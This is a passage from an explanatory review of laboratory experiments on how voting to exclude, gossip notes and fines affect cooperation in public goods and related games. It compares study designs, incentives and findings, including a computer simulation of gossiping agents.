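Even a small voting fee removes a purely selfish player's reason to contribute. Cinyabuguma and colleagues gave players 10 experimental dollars per round and charged them 25 experimental cents for each vote that helped to expel someone. A selfish player expects to earn 10 dollars in the last round whoever is in the group, and so won't pay even 25 cents beforehand to expel a free-rider. Without the threat of expulsion, nobody contributes in the next-to-last round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

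Players in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment paid to expel free-riders, and contributions were high. The researchers conclude that some people want to punish free-riders, or at least that enough players suspect others of wanting to. That suspicion gives even a selfish player a reason to contribute. It can also make expelling someone profitable, if fear of being expelled leads the remaining members to increase their contributions by more than the group lost through the expulsion.

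Selfish concern for reputation probably explains only part of why people cooperate. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) compared one-off and repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that reputation building alone couldn't explain the cooperation in either kind of game, and altruism alone couldn't explain it in the repeated one.

### Why didn't contributions collapse in 2014?

Cinyabuguma and colleagues told their players which round was the last, and contributions dropped sharply in that round. The researchers infer that fear of expulsion, more than trust, had kept contributions high. There was no similar drop in the 2014 study, where even players who had started the ostracism game as low contributors gave most of their points in round six.

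The 2014 players may not have known that round six was the last. Feinberg and colleagues don't say in the article whether the instructions gave the number of rounds, but some players wrote notes after round six, when there were no next partners to read them. Players in the gossip game wrote an average of 5.1 notes each, so even if every player wrote one after each of the first five rounds, about a tenth must also have written one after round six. The real share was probably higher. Some may have just wanted to complain, but others probably expected another round. But everyone played three games of six rounds, so an attentive player could have guessed the length by the second game.

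The threat of exclusion can still work if players are unsure when the game will end. If a player thinks there will be another round with probability s, a selfish player does better by contributing when s × p × E is above 5. Suppose E is 16 and a free-rider expects three negative notes, which would raise the risk of exclusion by about 61 percentage points (p = 0.61). That player should contribute if another round seems at least slightly more likely than not.

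Players who knew which round was last might also have kept contributing. Cinyabuguma and colleagues note that experimental economists find people slow to learn backward induction. Conditional cooperators also have no reason to stop if they expect the others to continue. Repeating the 2014 game with the last round announced would show how much the players' uncertainty mattered. A sharp drop in last-round contributions wouldn't prove that fear had been the only motive, because conditional cooperators might also stop if they expected everyone else to. The experimenter would need to ask players, before their final contributions, what they expected from the others.

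## Does voting people out work without gossip?

Voting people out can raise contributions without gossip if players have another way to learn who has contributed. In most experiments that test this, groups stay together and players see everyone's contribution before they vote. The remaining players then typically give more than 70 percent of their endowment, in games where contributions otherwise collapse. The effect lasts only as long as players expect another vote.

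### A group of sixteen

Cinyabuguma and colleagues ran what they believed was the first experiment of this kind, with 128 undergraduates at Brown University in groups of 16. Each experimental dollar contributed returned only 0.2 to each member (the marginal return), but 3.2 to the group in total. Each player earned 32 experimental dollars in a round if everyone contributed everything, and 10 if nobody contributed.

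After each of the 15 rounds, players saw each other member's last three contributions and average contribution so far, with members identified by letters. In the version with expulsion, players could then vote against as many members as they liked. If at least half of the group voted against someone, that person spent the rest of the game in a second group with half the endowment and no votes. Contributing could benefit the second group only if it had at least six members, which it never did. Most of the people in it soon stopped contributing and earned 5 dollars a round.

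Four groups played first without expulsion and then with it. Without expulsion, their contributions fell from 67 percent of the endowment to 31 percent by round three and 8 percent in the last round. When expulsion was possible, they started at 83 percent, and those still in the original group were giving almost 98 percent by round 12.

The other four groups played the expulsion game twice. In the first game, they began by contributing 87 percent and gave between 90 and 94 percent from round 2 until the next-to-last round, which shows that the threat of expulsion works even if people haven't first seen contributions collapse. In the second, they began at 95 percent, and every remaining member of every group contributed everything from round 10 to round 13.

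Groups expelled few people. The average was 4.5 out of 16 in groups that had first played without expulsion, 2.25 in groups that started with it, and 1.25 when those groups played again. Everyone expelled was either the lowest contributor or the second-lowest, who was expelled only together with the lowest. Not all of them were free-riders, since just before being expelled they had contributed an average of a little over 6 of their 10 dollars. Expelling one of them could therefore cost each remaining member about $1.20 in every later round.

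Players also saw how many votes each member had received, so even votes too few to expel someone served as a warning. The more votes a player received, the more they raised their next contribution. But players who had received no votes gave slightly less, on average, after seeing others expelled. Cinyabuguma and colleagues attribute this drop to a few of the highest contributors, who had noticed that people could give less than they did without being expelled.

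People who contributed more on average cast fewer votes against low contributors, whereas in the 2014 experiment higher contributors tended to write more notes. Criticising free-riders may appeal to different people than voting to expel them does.

Removing low contributors explains only part of the rise. Of the 52 players who took part in both versions and were never expelled, 51 gave more when expulsion was possible, and the other gave everything in both games. Average earnings, including those of people sent to the second group, were higher in each of the 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it.

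Contributions fell sharply in the last round, which no vote followed, but players who then started a second expulsion game went straight back to contributing almost everything. Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that contributions fall much less at the end of experiments where players can talk to each other or where high contributors end up in groups of their own. They suggest that the threat of expulsion makes it harder for players to trust each other, because nobody can tell who would have contributed without it. This is plausible, but the experiments they compare also differ in other ways.

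### When the group can't spare anyone

If everyone in a group of 16 contributes fully, losing one member reduces the others' earnings only slightly, from 32 dollars a round to 30. To test whether people would still expel each other if it cost them more, Maier-Rigaud and colleagues put 96 students in Bonn into groups of six with a marginal return of 0.6. Full contributions by all six gave each player 36 tokens, and losing one member reduced that to 30 for the rest of the game.

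Each group played ten rounds with expulsion and ten without, and half of the groups played the expulsion rounds first. Players could cast one free vote per round, and three votes were enough to expel someone from a group of five or six. Expelled players still received their 10 tokens each round but could no longer take part in the game. Voters saw only the current round's contributions, without names, so they could not take a player's earlier behaviour into account.

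Across the 16 groups, the students voted out 33 people, about a third of the participants. They expelled nine in the first round, seven in the second, nine over the next six rounds, and four in each of the last two.

Because so many players were expelled, the results depend on whether the average includes them. The gross average covers only the players still in the group. The net average divides the same contributions by the original six members, so an expelled player counts as contributing zero. If the 80 of 96 players who remained after round two gave 85 percent of their endowment, the net average would be 71 percent. After the first few rounds, gross contributions were above 80 percent and net contributions were around 70 percent, while contributions without expulsion fell sharply.

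The effect on earnings is less certain. In the abstract of their 2005 preprint, Maier-Rigaud and colleagues call the increase in net earnings "positive and significant", but in the text they report only what they call a weak 7 percent significance level, which misses the usual 5 percent cut-off. In the abstract of the version published in 2010, they describe the effect simply as positive. Expulsion probably didn't reduce earnings overall, despite the loss of so many members, and may have raised them somewhat.

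According to the 2010 abstract, expulsion raised contributions significantly except in the first and last periods. The last-period result fits the fall in contributions at Brown. The first-period result fits less well, because players at Brown and in the 2014 experiment gave more as soon as they knew that exclusion was possible. The students in Bonn seem to have needed to see the vote used before they gave more.

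### Do groups want the power to exclude?

In these experiments, researchers imposed the vote. A group that chose it might use it better, or the people who chose it might already be more cooperative. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (2020), Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger tested both possibilities with 460 students in Magdeburg. Groups of five played four phases of five rounds, with a marginal return of 0.4. Before each phase, some groups decided by majority whether to allow exclusion. Excluded players stayed out until the end of the phase and kept their endowment.

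Only 37 percent of people voted for exclusion before the first phase, but 80 percent did before the fourth, by which time 22 of the 23 groups were using it. In another version, choosing exclusion cut everyone's endowment by a fifth, even if the group excluded nobody. Support was lower but still grew, from 16 to 49 percent.

In the version without the fee, players contributed 41 percent of their endowment when their group had no power to exclude, and 76 percent when it did. The second figure leaves out excluded players. Counting them as contributing nothing lowers it to roughly 65 percent, since the average group had 4.3 members left. Average earnings, including those of excluded players, were about 16 tokens per round with exclusion and 14 without. When groups had to pay the fee, earnings with exclusion fell to about 12. Many cooperative players still voted for exclusion, which Dannenberg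 and colleagues take as a sign that they cared about a fair outcome as well as money.

To test whether contributions were high only because cooperative groups had chosen exclusion, the researchers assigned other groups the same sequences of games. These groups contributed 73 percent under exclusion, compared with 76 percent in the groups that had chosen it, and the difference was not significant. So voting people out works about as well when somebody else imposes it.

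When a group first played with exclusion, members who had voted for it gave 83 percent of their endowment in the opening round, and members who had voted against it gave 59 percent. In the game without exclusion, supporters and opponents gave almost the same, 61 and 56 percent. Many supporters seem to have been conditional cooperators, willing to give a lot once they had some protection against free-riders. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people contribute out of reassurance rather than fear, although supporters may also have been more alert to the danger of being voted out.

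Players contributed less when they couldn't be voted out. There was no vote after the fifth round of a phase, and contributions in that round dropped to about the level of the game without exclusion. This happened in phase after phase, even though players knew the same group would play together again a minute later.

### How long should exclusion last?

In theory, a longer exclusion should deter free-riding more, but it also deprives the group of a possible contributor for longer. In *Ostracism* (2015), Neuhofer calculates earnings for a group of six playing ten rounds. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 240 points. A persistent free-rider among full contributors earns 175 if the group excludes them every other round, and 75 if it expels them permanently after the first. Neuhofer predicted that permanent exclusion would produce higher contributions but lower total earnings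 than temporary exclusion. In *Long-and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game*, Kittel and Neuhofer compared the two in a laboratory and found that permanent exclusion led to both higher contributions and higher efficiency.

Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, compared shorter periods of exclusion and tracked what people did after they returned. Their 208 participants in Lyon played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each round, a shared account started with 20 units per member, and players decided how much to take out. Each unit left in the account paid 0.4 units to every member, so leaving a unit was equivalent to contributing one at a marginal return of 0.4. Two votes excluded a player, who then received 10 units per round while excluded.

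| Exclusion | Share left in the account | Average earnings per round | Earnings of players not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not possible | 15% | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| One round | 49% | 21.6 | 24.8 |
| Three rounds | 75% | 22.6 | 26.2 |
| One to three rounds, chosen by vote | 64% | 22.5 | 26.2 |

The incentives help explain the difference between one round and three. A player who took all 20 units instead of none gained 12. If the rest of the group cooperated fully, an excluded player lost 22 units per round, receiving 10 instead of 32. Free-riding would therefore be unprofitable if it raised the risk of exclusion by 55 percentage points when exclusion lasted one round, or by 18 points when it lasted three. The equivalent figure for the 2014 game is 25 points, because excluded players lost all their earnings for the round.

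None of the changes in average earnings was significant. The gains from better cooperation roughly covered the losses of excluded players, so exclusion mostly moved money from free-riders to cooperators.

### Coming back

In the Lyon experiment, players who returned to the group took less from the account than they had before their exclusion. As in the 2014 experiment, some of that drop is probably regression to the mean. Comparing long and short exclusions is more informative, because everyone in that comparison had been voted out. When the experimenters fixed the length, people returning after three rounds took about 4 units less than people returning after one, after adjusting for how much they had taken before exclusion.

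The pattern reversed when the group chose the length of the exclusion. Players excluded for two or three rounds then took about 3 units more on their return than players excluded for one. Solda and Villeval point out that groups gave longer exclusions to persistent free-riders, who may have kept free-riding when they came back. They add that the returning players may also have been angry or trying to make up for lost earnings.

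Some returning players wanted revenge. When the length of exclusion was fixed, 43 percent of players returning from a one-round exclusion immediately voted to exclude every other member of the group, as did 27 percent of those returning from three rounds. When the group chose the length, 8 percent did so after one round and 46 percent after three. Solda and Villeval conclude that people react to the intention behind a punishment, and that a short exclusion looks forgiving when the group could have imposed a longer one. That may be right, but players who received the shortest exclusion had usually behaved better beforehand, and the statistical controls may not fully account for that difference.

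Dannenberg and colleagues make one of the comparisons missing from the 2014 study, between low contributors who received a vote but stayed in the group and low contributors who received no votes. Both moved closer to the others' average in the next round, as regression to the mean would predict, but those who had received a vote moved further, so a vote seems to have some effect of its own. When excluded players returned in a later phase, they gave more than before but still less than the rest, and their groups were more likely than average to exclude them again.

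### Warnings, single votes and automatic exclusion

*Two strikes and you are out!* (Levy, 2019) tested whether groups do better when they must warn players before excluding them. The participants were 102 students in Sydney, in groups of six. In some groups, the first majority vote against a player only gave them a strike, and a second excluded them for the rest of the game. Players contributed an average of 6.25 out of 10 before a strike and 7.33 after it. But these groups contributed less than groups that could exclude people immediately, because players without a strike couldn't be excluded yet. Groups with strikes had an average of 4.6 members and groups without them 5.1, though this difference wasn't significant. The informal warnings at Brown probably worked better because a player who received a few votes in one round could be excluded in the next.

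*Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* concludes that expulsion may not help unless it can happen in every round. In that study, groups played 15 rounds but could vote people out just once, after round five, and achieved only about 58 percent efficiency.

At the other extreme, a fixed rule can make exclusion certain. In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) had the computer exclude the lowest contributor instead of holding a vote. Their groups of four had a marginal return of 0.5, as in the 2014 game. The lowest contributor, or all of them if several tied, received nothing from the shared fund that round, but their contributions stayed in it. If everyone gave the same amount, the computer excluded nobody.

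This rule gives even a selfish player a reason to match the others. Suppose four players have 10 points each and all contribute 6, so each earns 16. A player who cuts their contribution to 5 becomes the lowest, gets nothing from the fund and earns only the 5 points they kept. A player who raises it to 7 earns 15.5, half a point less than before. The same holds for any amount from 0 to 10 that all four contribute: no player gains by changing their contribution alone. In theory, the group could therefore settle at any level, but contributions rose to almost 100 percent.

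Croson and colleagues also tried giving the excluded player's share of the fund to the others. Under this rule, the player who raised their contribution to 7 would collect the shares of all three others and earn 53 points, so selfish players should outbid each other until everyone contributes everything. This is a purer form of the rivalry that Feinberg and colleagues suspected in their game.

Automatic exclusion worked less well in a different game, in which the smallest contribution determined what the whole group produced. Excluding the lowest contributor didn't undo the loss in output, and some of the top contributors soon gave less. Contributions rose a lot only when the remaining players also received the excluded player's share.

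### Strangers with a record

All of these groups stayed together, so players could watch each other directly. *Reciprocity and exclusion in informal financial institutions* (Koike, Nakamaru and colleagues, 2018), an experiment on savings clubs, comes closest to a test with changing groups and an official record instead of notes.

In a rotating savings club, which is common in developing countries, members pay into a fund at every meeting and take turns receiving all of it. Members who have already had their turn are tempted to stop paying. In the experiment, 160 students in Tokyo played ten rounds of a game based on these clubs, in groups of four that were reshuffled at random after each round. Each round had four payouts, one to each member, and earlier payouts were worth more.

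In one version, players saw how often each member of their new group had contributed in earlier rounds and could then vote to exclude someone. As in the 2014 study, two votes excluded a player for one round. An excluded player kept the points they could otherwise have contributed.

Members who were still waiting for their payout made 81 percent of their payments with the vote and 44 percent without it. Among members who had already received theirs, the figures were 62 and 18 percent. Voters excluded low contributors 72 percent of the time and everyone else 6 percent of the time. Average earnings rose by about 6 percent. Payments fell in the last round, too.

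So strangers can use a vote effectively without gossip if they have a reliable record. But a savings club isn't quite a public goods game, because members can refuse to pay one particular person. They did so even without a vote, making only 4 percent of their payments to people who had not paid them. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Koike and colleagues ran only two sessions of each version, and the 20 people in each session kept meeting each other.

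Voting was less effective when the experimenters added a rule that members who had missed a payment forfeited their own payout. The rule made no clear difference on its own. When it was combined with voting, payments before the payout came to 56 percent, compared with 81 percent under voting alone. Koike and colleagues suggest that the rule replaced members' own retaliation rather than adding to it, but say their experiment can't settle how the two interact.

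### How the 2014 game differs

| Experiment | Group | What voters knew | Length of exclusion | What an excluded player received | Contributions without and with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | 4, new each round | Notes from last partners | One round | Nothing | 50% with notes alone, 71% with notes and vote |
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | 16, fixed | Each member's record | Rest of game | Half the endowment, in a second group | 67% falling to 8%; 83% rising to 98% before the last round |
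| Maier-Rigaud and colleagues | 6, fixed | This round's contributions | Rest of game | Full endowment | Sharp fall; above 80% (net about 70%) |
| Dannenberg and colleagues | 5, fixed | This round's contributions | Rest of a five-round phase | Full endowment | 41%; 76% |
| Solda and Villeval | 4, fixed | Each member's behaviour | One or three rounds | Half the endowment | 15%; 49% or 75% |
| Koike and colleagues | 4, new each round | Number of past payments | One round of four payments | Full endowment | 44%; 81% (before payout) |
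| Croson and colleagues | 4, fixed | No vote | One round | Whatever they had not contributed | Almost 100% with automatic exclusion |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because most of them leave out excluded players while the 2014 figures count them as zero.

The source of information matters less than one might expect from the 2014 study alone. Exclusion worked whether players had full records, only the latest contributions, or a count of past payments. None of these experiments added notes to a vote among players who already had this information, so gossip might still raise contributions further.

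The studies that varied the length of exclusion found more cooperation when exclusions were longer, so the 2014 result looks surprisingly strong for an exclusion of one round. The likely reason is that excluded players received nothing. In Lyon, where a one-round exclusion still left people with half their endowment, they cooperated only about halfway. But none of these experiments varied either the payment to excluded players or the group size while holding everything else constant.

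Because the groups changed every round, players in the 2014 experiment also couldn't take revenge on the people who had voted against them. In a lasting group, such as an office or a village, the person shut out would still be around and could retaliate.

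## Does gossip work without exclusion, and how does it compare with fines?

Gossip usually makes people more generous even when they can't exclude anyone, though the gains tend to be modest. Fines may raise contributions by about as much. But in the only experiment described here that tested both, players who could only fine each other lost almost a quarter of their earnings, while sending gossip notes was free. That experiment lasted four rounds, which is too short to show what fines can do.

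### Notes against fines

Wu and colleagues divided their 265 players among a plain public goods game (63 people), a game with notes to future partners (67), a game with fines (69) and a game with both notes and fines (66). In the games with fines, players saw what everyone in their group had contributed and could then assign up to five deduction points to each partner. Each deduction point took 1 point from the sender and 3 from the target, who never learned who had sent it.

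Players who could fine contributed 7.22 out of 10 points per round, compared with 6.60 for players who couldn't. This difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.23). Gossip notes raised contributions by 1.07 points, just short of statistical significance. The two gains differ by less than half a point, well within the margin of error, although Wu and colleagues conclude that gossip was more effective.

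The difference in earnings is much clearer. The published averages imply that players earned these totals over the four rounds:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Without fines | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| With fines | 48.5 | 61.8 |

Fines were expensive because each deduction point destroyed 4 points, 1 from the sender and 3 from the target. The experimenters doubled contributions to the shared fund, so each extra point contributed gained the group only 1 point. A deduction point therefore paid for itself only if it led people to contribute at least 4 more points later.

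That rarely happened. According to Wu and colleagues' supplement, players in the game with fines alone assigned an average of 1.2 deduction points per round and received about 1.0, so each lost roughly 4 points a round from giving and receiving fines. People in the plain game contributed about 6 points. Even if the fines had made everyone contribute everything, the extra earnings would barely have covered this loss.

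Notes raised earnings by an average of 8.4 points across the games with and without fines. Without fines, the gain was 3.4 points, or about 5 percent, which is no larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. With fines, it was 13.3 points, mainly because players who could write notes assigned 0.5 deduction points per round instead of 1.2. Players wrote about as many notes when they could also fine (2.2 per round) as when they couldn't (2.3).

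Many players seem to have regarded a bad note as punishment enough, and Feinberg, Cheng and Willer (2012) describe gossip this way in *Gossip as an effective and low-cost form of punishment*. The experiment is therefore better evidence that gossip replaces wasteful fines than that it raises earnings when nobody can fine. The 2014 experiment is better evidence for the second claim, because its players earned about 12 points more over six rounds with gossip than in the basic game.

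Wu and colleagues acknowledge that players in their study could send notes for free but had to pay to fine others. Making fines free to impose would have removed only a quarter of the direct loss from fines, because the other three quarters came out of the target's earnings. Charging for notes would reveal more, since players might then write fewer of them and go back to fining.

### Were four rounds enough?

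Four rounds were probably too few for a fair test of fines. The option to fine made no clear difference to contributions in the first two rounds. In the third and fourth, players who could fine contributed more. The difference was not quite significant in either round, but the change over time was significant (p = 0.006). In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the students who met new partners every round didn't earn more with fines until the last two of ten rounds.

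A short game also leaves little time for a fine to raise contributions enough to make up for the points it destroys. Someone fined after round one has three rounds left, and would have to contribute about 1.3 points more in each to make up for a single deduction point. A fine after round four, the last round, can't change any contribution, so it only destroys points. The threat of that fine might have persuaded the target to contribute more in round four, but the players would still have ended up with more points if the fine had not been carried out.

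Contributions also declined little across the four versions, from an average of 6.98 points in the first round to 6.57 in the last, so neither sanction had much decline to prevent. Fines had a much larger effect in Zurich partly because contributions there collapsed without them.

However, a longer game might not change the ranking, because the benefit of gossip can also grow. In the 2014 study, it roughly doubled after round one. An experiment would have to run both sanctions for ten or twenty rounds to show which gains more from the extra time.

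Wu and colleagues report that the more deduction points a player received, the more that player's contribution rose in the next round, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.48. But fines mostly go to low contributors, so part of that rise is probably regression to the mean.

Missing players weakened the test further. Stand-ins controlled by the experimenters filled 55 of the 320 places in the 20 sessions. They always contributed 5 points and never wrote notes or assigned fines, so about one player in six did not respond to either sanction. Including the stand-ins' contributions in the analysis reduces the estimated effect of notes to 0.87 points (p = 0.062).

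### After the notes stop

After the public goods game, Wu and colleagues had everyone play two rounds of a trust game, with a new partner each time and no notes or fines. One player, the investor, received 10 points and could send any number of them to the other. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the other player decided how much to return.

Investors who had played with notes sent 7.9 points, compared with 6.4 for those who had played without them. Their partners returned 40 percent of the tripled amount, compared with 32 percent. An investor breaks even if the partner returns a third, so investors gained slightly after a game with notes and lost slightly after a game without them. Having been able to fine others in the earlier game had no detectable effect on how much people sent or returned.

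Wu and colleagues suggest that gossip encourages people to think about long-term benefits, so they keep cooperating when the gossip stops. Or these players may have met more generous partners and expected to meet more of them. Either way, two rounds played straight after the first game don't show that the effect lasts.

*Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, gave a more mixed result. In it, 240 students at a Dutch university played in groups of three. Person A divided 100 units with person B. In some groups B had to accept the division (a dictator game), and in others B could reject it and leave both with nothing (an ultimatum game). A then played a trust game with person C, who was the investor. In half the groups, A knew from the start that C would see B's ratings of A's behaviour.

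The prospect of gossip raised the average amount A gave B from 43 units to 53 (p = 0.04). But it had no overall effect on how much A later returned to C, when there was nobody left to gossip to. After the dictator game, A returned 39 percent with gossip and 33 percent without it; after the ultimatum game, the figures were 23 percent and 33 percent.

The researchers had predicted something like this. People in an ultimatum game may be generous only because they fear rejection, and may then use their good reputation to exploit the next person. Each version had only 20 groups, so the finding needs to be replicated. Still, gossip doesn't reliably leave people more cooperative after it ends, and may sometimes leave them less cooperative.

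### Compared with silence

Most experiments compare gossip with a version of the game in which nobody can pass anything on. These experiments can show how much difference gossip makes in total, but not why. Players who read notes learn whom to trust and what other people consider a decent contribution. Players who know that others may write about them have a reason to behave well. Wu and colleagues add that people may have cooperated more merely because they could communicate. An experimenter could check this by letting players send notes to the next group about anything except each other.

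To isolate the fear of gossip, Piazza and Bering (2008), in *Concerns about reputation via gossip promote generous allocations in an economic game*, asked participants to divide money with an anonymous person. They told half of the participants that this person would discuss the decision with a third person. Those participants gave more, but the difference was significant only when the third person knew who they were. People may care less about gossip that can't be traced to them, although a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the effect of gossip differed between the groups.

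In *How the grapevine keeps you in line* (2011), Beersma and Van Kleef also found that people contributed more to their group when they thought its members were likely to gossip and those members could tell who had given what. The experiment varied both conditions.

The notes in the 2014 experiment only partly met that condition, because they reached each player's next group but couldn't cause embarrassment outside the laboratory. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of gossip among colleagues or neighbours, who know exactly whom a story is about.

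The threat of gossip also works on less generous people. In the last of four experiments in *The virtues of gossip* (2012), by Feinberg, Willer and colleagues, 300 people recruited through Craigslist played an online trust game for raffle tickets. Some knew that observers could send a note about them to the next players. According to Medical Xpress' *Gossip can have social and psychological benefits* (2012), this threat made nearly all players more generous, especially those who had scored low on an altruism questionnaire. This suggests that gossip changes the behaviour of people who wouldn't otherwise cooperate.

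### Compared with the record

Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues tested how well gossip can replace direct observation in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (2007), with 126 biology students in groups of nine. In each round, a student could pay €1.25 to give a partner €2. The students first played with their partners' past decisions on the screen. They then wrote comments of up to 50 characters about other players' decisions, and later decided whether to give to someone based only on such a comment.

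Students who saw a partner's last six decisions gave to about 27 percent of partners who had never given and about 79 percent of those who had always given. When students saw only a comment about those decisions, the range narrowed to roughly 48 to 60 percent, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. Writers had described generous partners more favourably than stingy ones, and readers largely understood what they meant. But readers reacted less strongly to a comment than to the record it described, perhaps because they doubted extreme comments.

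So a single comment is a poor substitute for seeing what someone did. But in a later experiment with 132 students, Sommerfeld and colleagues found that reading several comments about a partner made it easier to direct help to people who had helped others.

Notes in the public goods experiments probably lost less information, because players could receive up to three and many notes gave the exact contribution. In one case, a note said that a player had contributed nothing, while two others said that the same player had contributed everything, so a reader with only the first would have been badly misled. Several notes also passed on older news. One of Wu and colleagues' players wrote that a partner had "Paid half, apparently also did so in first round". The two had not met before, so the writer must have got the second part from somebody else's note. A reputation could therefore last longer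 than one round, which gives a selfish player more reason to contribute than if each note covered only a single round.

Sommerfeld and colleagues also showed students a partner's full record along with a comment the researchers had prepared. The students believed the comment described the decisions on the screen, so it added no information. Yet 62 percent gave when they saw only the record, compared with 75 percent when they also saw a favourable comment and 50 percent when they also saw an unfavourable one. Telling students whether a comment's writer was nice or nasty made no significant difference to how they acted on it.

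The 2014 experiment left open whether voters needed the gossip or only the facts in it. In the German and Austrian experiment, other people's opinions changed decisions even when everyone had the facts, so opinions might well sway a vote too. But those opinions changed decisions in both directions, so adding gossip to a public record wouldn't necessarily raise cooperation. It could just as easily turn people against someone who had contributed plenty.

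### Why do people gossip when it costs them?

Notes were free in the 2014 and 2016 experiments, so those experiments show little about how much people want to gossip. The other three experiments in *The virtues of gossip* address this directly.

In the first study, 51 people wearing heart-rate monitors watched the scores of two players, and their heart rates rose when they saw one player keep all the points. Most of them chose to warn the cheat's next partner, which limited the rise. In the second study, with 111 participants, those who scored as more altruistic felt worse about the cheating and were more likely to send a note. They also reported feeling relieved that they could send one.

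In the third, observers could send a note only if they gave up their pay for the study, and the note couldn't reduce the selfish player's score. Medical Xpress reports that a large majority sent one anyway.

That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people gossip mainly to punish, because these observers paid to gossip even though the cheat would lose nothing. They may have wanted to protect the next player, and Feinberg calls helping others a central reason for gossiping. Or they may have wanted to relieve their own frustration. An experimenter could separate these motives by testing whether observers would pay as much to write down a complaint that nobody would read.

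A note can still act as a punishment, whatever the writer's motive, if later partners treat its subject worse. The observers' willingness to pay suggests that players in a public goods game would still gossip if it carried a small charge. But these observers were bystanders, and a player who has just lost money to a free-rider may be angrier, or less willing to lose more.

### Competing to look generous

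People may also contribute to earn good gossip, if it can get them into a better group. Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, tested this with 160 students in Valencia, in sessions of 16. The students played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 50 points per round and a marginal return of 0.375. They then had five minutes to send each other messages about who cooperated and who didn't. They changed groups, played another ten rounds and exchanged messages again.

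Finally, two randomly chosen leaders divided everyone into two groups of eight by taking turns picking players, and each group played one round. Both groups kept their earnings from this round in five of the ten sessions, while only the group that contributed more kept its earnings in the other five. Nobody sat out, but in these competitive sessions a player with a poor reputation risked ending up in the losing group.

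Students in the competitive sessions contributed more throughout, and the evidence for a difference grew stronger as the final selection approached (p = 0.03 in the first ten rounds and 0.003 in the second ten). They also kept contributing near the end of each set of rounds, when contributions usually fall. The test statistic for the last round implies that all ten competitive groups contributed more than any of the ten non-competitive groups.

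The final round is weak evidence about reputation, though, because the leaders had already chosen and students had a direct reason to contribute, since their group had to outdo the other one to be paid. The second ten rounds are better evidence that people were trying to look generous, because they could still influence whether a leader picked them.

Giardini and colleagues varied whether the two final groups competed for payment. Every session included gossip, so their experiment can't show that gossip raised contributions. They also didn't vary whether leaders could choose their partners, so their conclusion that partner choice increases cooperation goes further than the comparison supports.

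Their most useful findings are about honesty. Students had to build their messages from set phrases, starting with either "I know that" or "Someone told me that". Of the messages that began with "I know that", 62 percent were truthful and 22 percent said the opposite of what the sender had seen. Most of the rest were about people the sender had never played with. Of the messages that began with "Someone told me that", 39 percent were false. Attributing a lie to an unnamed source makes it harder to blame the sender.

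These figures may overstate how much people lied. The researchers counted someone as cooperative if that person had contributed more than the sender's group average, so a student with a stricter standard could be counted as lying. The results were similar when the researchers set the threshold at half of the endowment, but students may not have used that standard either.

In the competitive sessions, students who contributed more also sent a larger share of truthful messages. Giardini and colleagues argue that generous people benefit from accurate gossip, because it helps leaders find them, while free-riders benefit from confusion. Over all sessions, the share of truthful messages would be about 20 percentage points higher for someone who contributed the full 50 points than for someone who contributed nothing. But contributions explained only about 6 percent of the variation in truthfulness,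 and their link with outright false messages was not significant over all sessions. Judging gossip by its source's generosity would therefore be risky. The source's motive may matter more, if *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* is right.

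## When do gossip and ostracism fail or do harm?

Gossip can lower cooperation when it spreads mostly bad news, even if the news is true. Groups sometimes want to ostracize their most generous members, and people may become less generous towards a group that has ostracized them. The 2014 experiment was largely free of these problems, but its players had seen exactly what everyone contributed and gained nothing by lying.

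### When the news is mostly bad

In *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022) object that many experiments that found gossip beneficial compared it only with silence, so the benefit may come simply from people having reputations. They add that most of these experiments gave people no reason to gossip selfishly, and so covered only gossip that helps the listener.

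The researchers tested both points in a computer simulation whose agents follow fixed rules and don't use language models. The agents meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. An agent starts out cooperating about half the time, then becomes more willing to cooperate with those that have cooperated and less willing with those that have defected. In one version, agents learn only from their own encounters. In the others, each agent also tells its current partner about its previous one, and the listener always believes what it's told.

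Testori and colleagues compared three kinds of gossiping agents. "Pro-social" agents tell the truth. "Pro-self" agents always say that their previous partner defected, to make others look bad. "Emotion-venting" agents complain about partners who defected and keep quiet about those who cooperated.

With random pairs, truthful gossip produced about as much cooperation as first-hand experience alone, and the other two kinds produced much less. A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose that agents cooperate in a share x of encounters, and that each piece of good news raises a listener's willingness to cooperate by one step while each piece of bad news lowers it by one. After one encounter of its own and one chance to hear gossip, an agent's willingness changes on average as follows:

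| Gossip | Average change, in steps | Cooperation needed to avoid a decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2x − 1 | 50% |
| Truthful | 4x − 2 | 50% |
| Complaints only | 3x − 2 | 67% |
| Always negative | 2x − 2 | 100% |

Truthful gossip doubles the amount of news, so it speeds up any existing rise or fall in cooperation. When cooperation starts at 50 percent, truthful gossip doesn't change it on average, while the other two kinds of gossip lower it. Testori and colleagues confirmed the effect of truthful gossip by mixing agents that cooperated about 70 percent of the time with agents that did so about 30 percent of the time. Truthful gossip helped when the more cooperative agents were in the majority and hurt when they were in the minority.

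More forgiving agents, which overlooked the first three pieces of bad news about someone, also cooperated more when there was truthful gossip. But the bad news added up, and after about a thousand rounds most agents had a poor opinion of most others.

The simulation leaves out one of the main reasons to expect gossip to work, because its agents never cooperate to protect their reputations. In the 2014 experiment, players contributed more in the first round of the gossip game than in the basic game, before anyone had read a note. The agents could also fall back on their own experience of each other, while the 2014 players met new people every round. So the simulation is a better model of offices, where people can see some of each other's behaviour, than of groups of strangers.

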